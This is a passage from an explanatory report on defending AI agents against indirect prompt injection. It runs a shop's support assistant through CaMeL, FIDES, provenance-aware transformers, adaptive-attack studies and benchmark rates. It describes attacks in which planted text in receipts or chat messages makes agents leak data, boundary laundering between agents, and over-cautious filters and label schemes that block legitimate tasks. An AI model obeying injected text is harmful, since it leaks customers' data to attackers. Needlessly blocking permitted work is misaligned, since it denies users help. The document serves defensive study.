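In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. More than half of the phrase matches were not injections. Site operators had placed about 81% of the confirmed injections on their own sites. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise such pages, the models followed the injected text in at most 8% of trials when the pages were supplied as plain text, and in about 1% or less when the pages kept their structure.

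The web figures are a poor guide to the rate in a company's inbox, which could be much higher. An agent that reads ten random pages in each run and obeys 8% of the injections it meets would obey one injection in roughly 155,000 runs, far fewer than one in 1,000. But agents don't read pages at random, and a serious attacker puts the text where the victim's agent will look, such as in a support ticket or the comments on a product. Searching for known phrases also misses attackers who use different ones.

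Violations without an attacker can be orders of magnitude more common than those with one. The four agents that Lin and colleagues built sent unnecessary private data in 38% of requests. When a violation is that frequent, false alarms are a minor problem, and a team can find the violation by reading a few dozen traces.

### Reading an alert, and reading silence

A NeuroTaint alert means that a source probably influenced a sink, which is often what the product is meant to allow. For example, when a customer uploads a receipt and the assistant looks up its order number, text from an untrusted source reaches a database query, and the shop's map lists that pair as needed. TaintBench's labels deliberately don't indicate whether a flow is harmful. Even the forecast in the delayed case might be harmless if the person who asked for the operations report was entitled to see it.

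The investigator has to use the map to find the check that the boundary required before calling the flow a violation. In the receipt run, the mail tool lacked the required recipient check. The alert shortens the search for the missing check, and the map and the policy decision in the trace show whether a required check was missing.

A lack of alerts is harder to interpret, because the detector may have missed violations. NeuroTaint doesn't check for instructions hidden in images or disguised with lookalike characters, and it ignores any tool that nobody listed as a source or a sink. In STAC, 136 of the 483 attacks ended in an action that none of the five rules covered, such as a change to a calendar. The shop can measure part of this problem by planting harmless test violations in its own system and counting how many the detector reports. The tests can include violations that copy text word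 for word, reword it or delay it through memory, but not attacks that nobody has thought of.

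## Choosing defences from what the traces show

Once an investigator has found the missing check, the shop can use the trace to decide what kind of repair it needs. A lasting repair changes whatever let the receipt's text reach the email. Blocking address A wouldn't last, because the next receipt would contain a different address.

| What the trace shows | Change of design | At the support desk |
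|---|---|---|
| A source reached a sink by a path the product doesn't need | Remove the path | Take the mail tool away from any model call that has read a web page |
| Text from a source appears in a sink's argument | Let the program supply the value, restrict its type, or encode it | Take the recipient from the customer's account |
| A source changed which call the model made | Fix the plan before the planning model can read untrusted text | Decide whether to send an email from the customer's request alone |
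| A source influenced a later session | Store labels with each memory note and restore them on loading | Mark any note written after reading a receipt as untrusted |
| The model broke a rule that existed only in the prompt | Move the rule into a deterministic gate | Reject unapproved refunds above £50 in the payment code |

The changes for control influence and delayed reuse require the most work because they alter how the whole application runs. The other three usually take a small amount of ordinary code.

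A run can match several rows. The receipt supplied address A, and its instruction may also have changed what the model decided to do. Taking the recipient from the account prevents this leak whether or not the instruction changed the decision, so the shop should do that first. The receipt could still distort the summary or prompt a call to another tool. A trace shows only the path that one attack took, so the shop should also search its map for other sources that reach the same sink without a check.

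### Giving up flexibility on purpose

The stronger designs all restrict what an agent can do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents along seven dimensions, including who decides the order of steps, which tools are available and how long memory lasts. More flexibility on any dimension generally gives an attacker more routes of attack.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. Their patterns make agents safer by deliberately preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. The shop could restrict its assistant in three ways, starting with the strictest:

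- The model picks an action from a fixed menu and never reads the result. The program displays the parcel's status in a template.
- The model writes a complete plan before anything untrusted arrives, and the program follows it.
- A second model without tools reads the untrusted text and returns a value for the program to use, as in Brauchler's raincoat example.

The menu would cover most questions about parcels, but it would be useless for a research assistant, whose next step depends on what it has just read.

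The third option is close to the Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model chooses the actions and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. Willison (2023) proposed the pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* for assistants with access to private data and tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines it with a plan fixed in advance and a record of where each value came from.

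### CaMeL step by step

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to email her when her parcel will arrive. In CaMeL, the planning model reads her request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
order = get_latest_order()
page = fetch_tracking_page(order.tracking_no)
status = ask_quarantined_model("When will the parcel arrive?", page)
send_email(recipient=customer_email, body=status)
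```

The run then has four parts:

1. **The interpreter** executes the program and calls the tools. It keeps their results in variables such as `page`, which the planning model never reads.
2. **The quarantined model** reads the page and answers the question. It has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
3. **The data record** follows each value. The interpreter notes which sources the value came from and who may read it, and any value computed from others depends on their records too.
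4. **The policy check** runs before each tool call. It is an ordinary Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

If the tracking page contains an instruction to send the order to address A, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write a false or strange answer. It can't add a line to the program or change the recipient. The customer might still receive an email with the wrong delivery date.

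Separating the models protects the choice of calls but not the values passed to them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that reads messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who posts a false address in the channel can receive the message meant for Bob, even though the program runs exactly as written. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block the call.

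The planning model also has to write code for results it hasn't seen. It can include branches for different outcomes, such as a delayed or delivered parcel, and the page can influence which branch runs. But the plan can't handle a result that nobody anticipated.

### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, giving CaMeL the lowest attack success rate in the comparison. CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%) and 195 of the 629 tasks under attack (31%). The paper's own system completed 59 ordinary tasks (61%) and 356 tasks under attack (57%).

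The completion figures could easily understate CaMeL's performance, because a competing team ran it through an adapter. For example, CaMeL's planning model needs to know the format of every tool's result in advance, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify it.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added those formats and tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered average task success by 21.6 percentage points overall and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Ilia Shumailov, a co-author of the paper, also worked on CaMeL.

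### Extensions to several agents, whole plans and computer screens

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2 with no additional policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

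The first agent read the database and the coordinating agent requested a summary, and neither changed its plan. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction. As a result, the notification agent's planning model read the attacker's text and added the outside email. The design assumed that an agent's message would contain only what the user wanted, the same assumption that failed in the ServiceNow attack.

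Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, if users can ask the agents to pass results along. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

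They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

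CaMeLoT checks a whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a model of every order in which the steps could execute, then looks for an order that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives the example and tries to repair the plan. The shop's mail rule concerns earlier events, but CaMeLoT can also check rules about later ones, such as a rule that the agent must close every ticket it opens. Rules that depend on actual values, such as the names of permitted readers, can only be checked during the run. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

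Writing the plan in advance is much harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model has to anticipate the screens and error messages the agent might encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches per plan for such tasks, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo.

### How FIDES combines labels

A CaMeL plan is complete before it runs. FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), instead lets the model choose one step at a time and uses labels to decide which steps may execute. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

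When a program or model combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the label of *z*, derived from *x* and *y*, as:

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

For integrity, a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The shop used these rules on paper to rate each model call.

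Before a tool call, the program can apply two policies:

- **Trusted action** allows the call only if the model chose it, and wrote its arguments, in a trusted context.
- **Permitted flow** allows the call only if every recipient may read the data it sends.

A tool that only reads may need neither policy, but a payment tool needs the first. For a tool that sends data, the developer has to decide whether a call must satisfy both policies or only one.

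### Three calls at the support desk

The table follows the labels through customer C-1041's receipt run when a single model reads everything:

| Event | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
| Call 1: read the receipt | Untrusted; only C-1041 may read | Untrusted; only C-1041 may read |
| Call 2: look up the order | Trusted; only C-1041 may read | Untrusted; only C-1041 may read |
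| Call 3: email address A | The program blocks the call | Unchanged |

The program allows call 2 even though the context is already untrusted, because the tool can read only this customer's orders. The order record is trusted, but adding it doesn't make the context trusted again.

Call 3 breaks the trusted-action policy because the model chose it after reading the receipt, and it breaks the permitted-flow policy because A isn't a permitted reader of the order. If the model had addressed the email to C-1041 instead, the call would have broken only the trusted-action policy.

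Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data if either policy permits it. At the shop, this rule would allow the email to C-1041. It would also let a receipt cause the shop to send her a misleading email from its own address, since she is allowed to read the email's contents.

The either-or rule has another gap in the staff assistant. When the model mistakenly sent C-1041's delivery details to C-2210, it was acting on an employee's request and a record from the shop's database. Both were trusted, so the call would pass the trusted-action policy. The shop should therefore require permitted flow for customer records, regardless of the integrity label.

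Labels also have to persist when the assistant writes to memory. FIDES labels anything a tool writes with the combined label of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. If the assistant saves a note after reading the receipt, the note is untrusted, and loading it in a later session makes that session's context untrusted too.

### When every later action ends up blocked

Suppose the customer next asks for a £20 refund for a scratched table leg. She typed the request herself, and the amount is below the limit. But the receipt is still in the context, so the program blocks the payment, and would block every other payment in that session. This problem, called over-tainting, occurs because combining labels can only make them more restrictive, so one untrusted document can stop an agent from doing anything important.

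Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed, with no attack taking place.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with labels and checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

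The checks stopped every attack that broke a policy, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. But adding them to the ordinary agent made it nearly useless in Slack. FIDES recovered some of that usefulness by hiding untrusted results from the planning model.

FIDES puts a tool's result in a variable when reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. In the receipt run, the planning model would see only a name for the receipt's text. It could then ask a quarantined model to compare the receipt with the order, and email the customer the answer without reading it:

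```python
summary = query_llm("Compare the receipt with the order", receipt, order)
send_email(recipient=customer_email, body=summary)
```

The context, the recipient and the choice of tool all stay trusted. The policy can allow an untrusted body because the text goes only to the customer. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES also lets the planning model read a variable's contents when necessary, but doing so makes the model's context untrusted. With checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so the variables alone don't provide the guarantee.

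### Other ways to reduce over-tainting

A developer can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a yes or no, or to one option from a list. A yes-or-no answer conveys one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction to the planning model, so a policy could accept it as grounds for an action. But if the question is whether the receipt proves that the customer is owed a refund, an attacker only needs a forged receipt that produces a yes. The shop therefore still has to consider what each answer would cause. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

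**An application can ask the user to endorse data as trustworthy.** Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing ten tasks, each of which needs a tool call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. But the user has to see everything the model will read. In the ShadowLeak attack, the email's instructions were too small or pale to notice, so a user who endorsed the email after reading it on screen would have approved instructions they hadn't seen.

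**Telling the planning model about the policies** lets it do the important actions before opening anything untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues added this defence and endorsement to FIDES and called the result PRUDENTIA. A poor plan leads to more requests for approval, but the program still enforces the policies.

The evaluation tested four agents on AgentDojo with o3-mini. It counted an approval for each call that an agent couldn't make on its own, and assumed that the user always answered correctly.

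| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

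**A developer can track influence more precisely** by trying to work out which inputs affected an answer and combining only their labels. Costa and colleagues mention a method that regenerates the answer from the inputs judged influential. This keeps more of the context usable, but the labels are only as reliable as the method that selected the inputs.

### What labels don't stop

FIDES controls where data goes, but an outsider can also learn something from the agent's choice of action. Suppose the assistant contacts one courier for ordinary parcels and another for medical equipment. The second courier learns that the order is for medical equipment, even if the request contains no protected field. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect flows, because doing so would rule out almost any visible action after an agent had read private data.

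Refused calls can also leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a formal model of an agent that uses two models and CaMeL-style labels. The policy stops private notes from leaving, but an attacker who can see a refused call and its arguments may still learn what was in the notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in the formal model. The shop should therefore keep the arguments of refused calls out of error messages and out of any log that outsiders can read.

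### Separation inside the model

CaMeL and FIDES leave the model unchanged. Another approach tries to give the model a built-in distinction between instructions and data, which it otherwise lacks.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, propose provenance-aware transformers. The application gives each token a number for its origin: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted content. The model adds a learned vector for that number to the token's representation. It also uses the number to change attention. The score that token *i* gives to token *j*, before the model converts scores into attention weights, is:

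a(*i*, *j*) = q(*i*) · k(*j*) / √d + B(r(*i*), r(*j*))

The first part is the ordinary score, in which q and k are vectors computed from the two tokens and d is their dimension. The second part, B, is a learned adjustment that depends only on the two origins. At the start of training, B is set to a large negative value, −δ, wherever the user's or the model's tokens attend to untrusted ones. Converting scores into weights involves exponentials, so this adjustment multiplies an untrusted token's relative weight by e^(−δ). If δ were 10, the relative weight would shrink by a factor of about 22,000.

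Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models in two stages. The first used ordinary instructions to teach them what the origin numbers mean, and the second taught them to ignore injected text. On three sets of attacks unlike those in training, the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 17–24% to at most 0.03%. The same model fine-tuned without the new components still failed in up to 8.6% of cases. Most of the protection comes from the attention adjustment. When the researchers switched it off in the finished model, attacks from one test set succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 24% for the original model.

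The labels make the training problem easier than the real one. In the training data, the injected sentence has origin 3, while the document around it has origin 2. An application can't label a web page this way because it can't identify which sentence is the attack. It would have to label the whole page origin 3, and the model would then suppress the useful parts too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. At the support desk, a model that ignores the receipt can't compare it with the order.

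The usefulness test doesn't measure this drawback, because it uses ordinary instructions instead of untrusted documents. A judge preferred the modified Llama's answers in 48.8% of comparisons with the original, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for Mistral 7B was 42.7%.

Contextual integrity verification, one of two proposals from 2025 that add cryptography, attaches a signed origin label to each token and uses a hard mask inside the model to stop tokens of lower trust from influencing those of higher trust. The mask sets the forbidden attention weights to exactly zero, whereas a learned adjustment only makes them small. But an answer based on an untrusted receipt has to depend on that receipt, so it can't count as trusted.

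With signed prompt segments, the application signs each segment together with its source and trust level so that a verifier can detect forgery or alteration. This would catch a review disguised as part of the system prompt, as long as the model or the code around it acts on the verifier's result. However, a valid signature doesn't force an ordinary model to treat a segment as data.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
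|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add calls to an agent's plan, and each call meets the policies | The request, interpreter, records and policies are sound |
| FIDES | No tool call executes in breach of the label policies | The tools label their data correctly and the policies cover every harmful call |
| Provenance-aware transformers | Nothing absolute, but obeying untrusted text becomes much rarer | The application labels origins correctly and can modify the model |
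| Contextual integrity verification | Lower-trust tokens can't affect higher-trust ones inside the model | Labels and keys are sound, and the application can modify the model |
| Signed prompt segments | Nobody changed a segment or its label after signing | The keys stay secret and the receiver acts on the labels |

All five designs depend on correct labels or a correct decision about what to trust. If the shop's text extractor labels a stranger's receipt as internal data, each will treat the receipt's contents as trusted.

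### Whether strict separation is worth its cost

Costa and colleagues argue that critical work in companies, banking or medicine needs deterministic guarantees because filters and trained resistance can't give enough assurance. On this view, a filter may reduce the number of attacks that reach the boundary, but another defence must stop the attacks it misses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL for a similar reason, having seen little progress towards a robust solution in two and a half years.

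The case against strict separation rests on the tasks that agents no longer complete.

| Design and test | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent, AssetOpsBench, five models | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed |
| CaMeL in each agent, AssetOpsBench, two strongest models | 13.4 points fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL, AssetOpsBench, five models | A further 3.2 points |
| FIDES with checks, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | About 34 points, from 84% to 50% averaged over the four environments |

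Simpler defences also do well against standard attacks. In tests by Costa and colleagues, a filter that removed unneeded tools at the start of each task cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, all 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed even without CaMeL, so on that evidence adding CaMeL would only have made the model less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that conclusion because the benchmark's attacks may be weaker than attacks that adapt to their target.

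Kolluri and colleagues object to how these studies measure a defence's effect on task completion. The protected agent has to finish tasks without human help, while the unprotected agent may take any action without approval. Few companies would let an unprotected agent make payments without approval. If a person must approve each consequential action, it is fairer to compare how much each agent can do before it needs approval. With o3-mini, FIDES completed twice as many tasks as the unprotected agent on that measure.

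This argument is convincing for products that already ask for approval, but weaker for those that don't. It also covers only the approvals that security requires. A company may still want a person to check for honest mistakes, which labels don't catch.

How much a defence lowers task completion also depends on the task. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the planning model has to see untrusted data. Their percentages correspond to 26 tasks that need only fixed steps, 51 that also need a quarantined model to read the data, and 20 in which the next step depends on the data. An ideal planner could therefore complete at least 77 of the 97 tasks (79%) without seeing untrusted text. FIDES with GPT-4o completed about half, so much of the loss came from the model's difficulty in using variables. Better models should have less difficulty, and FIDES did improve with OpenAI's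 o1 reasoning model.

The other 20 tasks conflict with the defence itself. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what a defence against injected instructions is meant to prevent. A stronger model can't remove this conflict, so either a person has to approve the instructions or the developer has to limit the actions they can trigger.

Strict separation therefore suits the support desk better than you would expect from the benchmark averages. The desk's tasks are short and predictable, and few require the assistant to take instructions from a document. A filter is still worth having if it's cheap, because it can stop crude attacks before they distort a reply. But the shop shouldn't rely on it to protect payments or customer records.

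### What products use now

Products mostly rely on human approval for consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues (February 2026) give OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as examples. In Visual Studio Code, Copilot's chat can make read-only calls without asking, but needs the user's approval for others. Kolluri and colleagues argue that such products use imperfect rules to decide when to ask, and lack the information that labels would provide about where data came from.

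The incidents in earlier sections involved other controls, such as the link filter that EchoLeak got past and the isolated jobs in OpenAI's Codex workflow. These restrict particular routes but don't track a value from its source to a sink.

CaMeL and FIDES are available as research code, and their results come from benchmarks, so it is unclear how much work it would take to label a company's real data or how often the labels would be wrong. Labelling can involve a lot of judgement. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't use that method because it doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

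The shop can use the main ideas without adopting a complete system. A model with no access to tools can read receipts and courier pages, and the program can accept only a date, a status or a short summary from it. The shop can also store an origin label with every memory note, so that the payment tool can require approval whenever an untrusted note or document is in the context. This needs two labels and a few lines in each tool, though someone has to make sure every new tool sets the labels too.

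## Testing whether the defences hold

The furniture shop's new controls will probably stop the receipt that prompted them, because someone wrote them with that receipt in mind. To learn whether they stop other receipts, and whether customers can still get help, the shop needs a test procedure:

1. State the forbidden effect as a source and a sink. For example: text in an attachment causes an email containing order data to reach an address that isn't on the customer's account.
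2. Count an attack as successful if that effect happens, whatever the model writes.
3. Run ordinary tasks too, with the defence on and off, and with and without an attack.
4. Tell the tester how the defence works, and allow time to adapt to it.
5. Keep every past violation and replay it after each change to the model, prompts, tools or settings.

A claim such as "the assistant resists prompt injection" is too vague to test, because nobody has agreed what result would refute it. The shop's map has ten closed pairs and eight pairs with a check, so there are 18 effects to test.

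### Measuring the effect

For the email test, the shop can connect the assistant to a mail server that records messages without delivering them. The attack succeeds if the server receives order data addressed to anyone but the customer.

A tester who judges a defence by the model's reply can miss a successful attack or count a failed attack as successful. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs sent a malicious email to Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail. The agent warned its owner only after running the code in the email, so a test that looked for a warning would have recorded a successful defence. Eric (2026), in *第二週回顧*, describes the opposite error in a 50-run test of a summariser. The model refused an attack but quoted the attack's marker string in its refusal, so a search for that string would have counted the refusal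 as a leak.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how often models cause bad outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data, in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. GPT-6 Astra caused a bad outcome in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions about when to ask for approval lowered the rates to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. Even with these instructions, Astra's rate for leaking data was 4.5%. The shop should therefore include confusing but honest requests in its tests.

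### Measuring lost usefulness

A defence that blocks everything would pass every attack test. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a filter, PromptGuard, that comes close to this. It discards any email or document it flags, along with the data the agent needed. In one test it blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, a method for training agents to resist injection, but the agent behind the filter completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks during the attack. A small model trained with PIPETTE completed 64.95% of tasks when there was no attack, up from 61.86% before the training.

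An attacker can exploit an overcautious filter without stealing anything. If one planted sentence on a courier's website makes the filter discard the page, customers can't find out where their parcels are. The shop would miss this if it measured usefulness only on pages without planted text.

### Why replaying old attacks isn't enough

Replaying an old attack shows whether a change has allowed it to succeed again. OpenAI tests new models this way against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse) from earlier testing. The shop would save the receipt with its trace and replay it several times after each change.

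A large collection of old attacks can contain few distinct techniques. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks they had chosen as weak spots. At worst, the new attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 11 for the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

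A gap of that size could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few techniques. A supplier that advertises thousands of blocked attacks should therefore also state how many techniques those attacks used.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks against 12 published defences. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

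| Kind of defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording that marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers, every case tested for StruQ |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor |
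| Secret knowledge | Uses a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Every case tested for Data Sentinel, 76–95% for MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, while the others mainly address prompt injection. Some of these defences had looked excellent against fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

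The tester should know the defence, because the attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people collectively succeeded every time. A company that can afford only an automated test should expect it to miss attacks that a skilled person would find.

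These rates don't predict how often a single malicious receipt would work at the support desk. The automated attacks had many tries, and those against filters had access to the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't see. The experiments also used older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiments do show that working attacks existed and that a determined attacker could find them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

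All 12 defences in the study depend on how a model reacts to text, so an attacker can search for text that produces the wrong reaction. No wording in a receipt can change a recipient that the program takes from the customer's account, which is a reason to expect deterministic gates to do better. The study provides no evidence either way, because it did not attack any deterministic gates, information-flow control or designs that fix a plan before reading untrusted text. It cites CaMeL but does not test it.

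### Results for current models

The most useful public figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark builds on a public competition in which participants planted instructions in material that agents would read, and tried to cause harm such as data theft or unwanted payments. The paper describing the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from several model makers and from the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies.

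Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the card for GPT-6 Astra both report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Attacks in the test set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,130 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 1,130 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0% |
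| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5% |

With one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figures from the two cards aren't directly comparable, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. The larger set adds attacks from a later round of the competition, which may explain the difference. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. Opus 5 may well be more resistant than Astra, but their scores of 2.0% and 8.5% don't measure by how much.

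Both sets are fixed, so the 15 attempts don't represent an attacker who learns from each failure. Anthropic kept the attacks that worked well across several models, so the set is hard but not tailored to any one model.

A model's apparent failure rate can vary considerably with the test used. In OpenAI's internal test, which uses an automated attacker and averages over individual queries, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, a failure rate of 0.21%. The 8.5% in the table is about 40 times as high.

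Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For browser agents running Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 test scenarios.

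Graphical interfaces may still be a weak point for smaller models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, nearly matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers. But it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when it used a graphical interface. Most of these tests excluded the safeguards that customers get.

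Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

Independent testers can try attacks that a model's maker did not. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and uses fixed code to check whether an attack worked. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Because it sells AI security services, buyers have reason to ask for the traces behind that claim.

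### What zero successes can show

Suppose the shop runs 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack really had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The shop can therefore rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.5%. If the 129 browser scenarios count as independent trials, the bound for Opus 5 is about 2.3%.

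The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that real attacks resemble those in the test. Running 30 attacks ten times each gives less information than running 300 different ones. A real attacker also looks for whatever the test left out. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that no attack succeeded in a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, but that a researcher's targeted attack later worked roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

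### Why a small rate grows with repeated attempts

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time may seem like a minor problem, but sending another email costs almost nothing. If 100 attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%

The attempts don't have to target one person. An attacker could send one email to each of 100 companies that use the same assistant.

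Real attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on this older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The difference is probably because some scenarios gave way quickly while others resisted almost every attempt. When scenarios vary this much, calculating from the average single-attempt rate overstates how often repeated attempts succeed.

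An attacker who adapts can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts use what earlier ones revealed. The agents trained with PIPETTE stopped more than 99.5% of standard attacks on AgentDojo, but attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The shop should therefore ask for success rates measured at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating them from a single-attempt figure.

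### When three filters are no better than one

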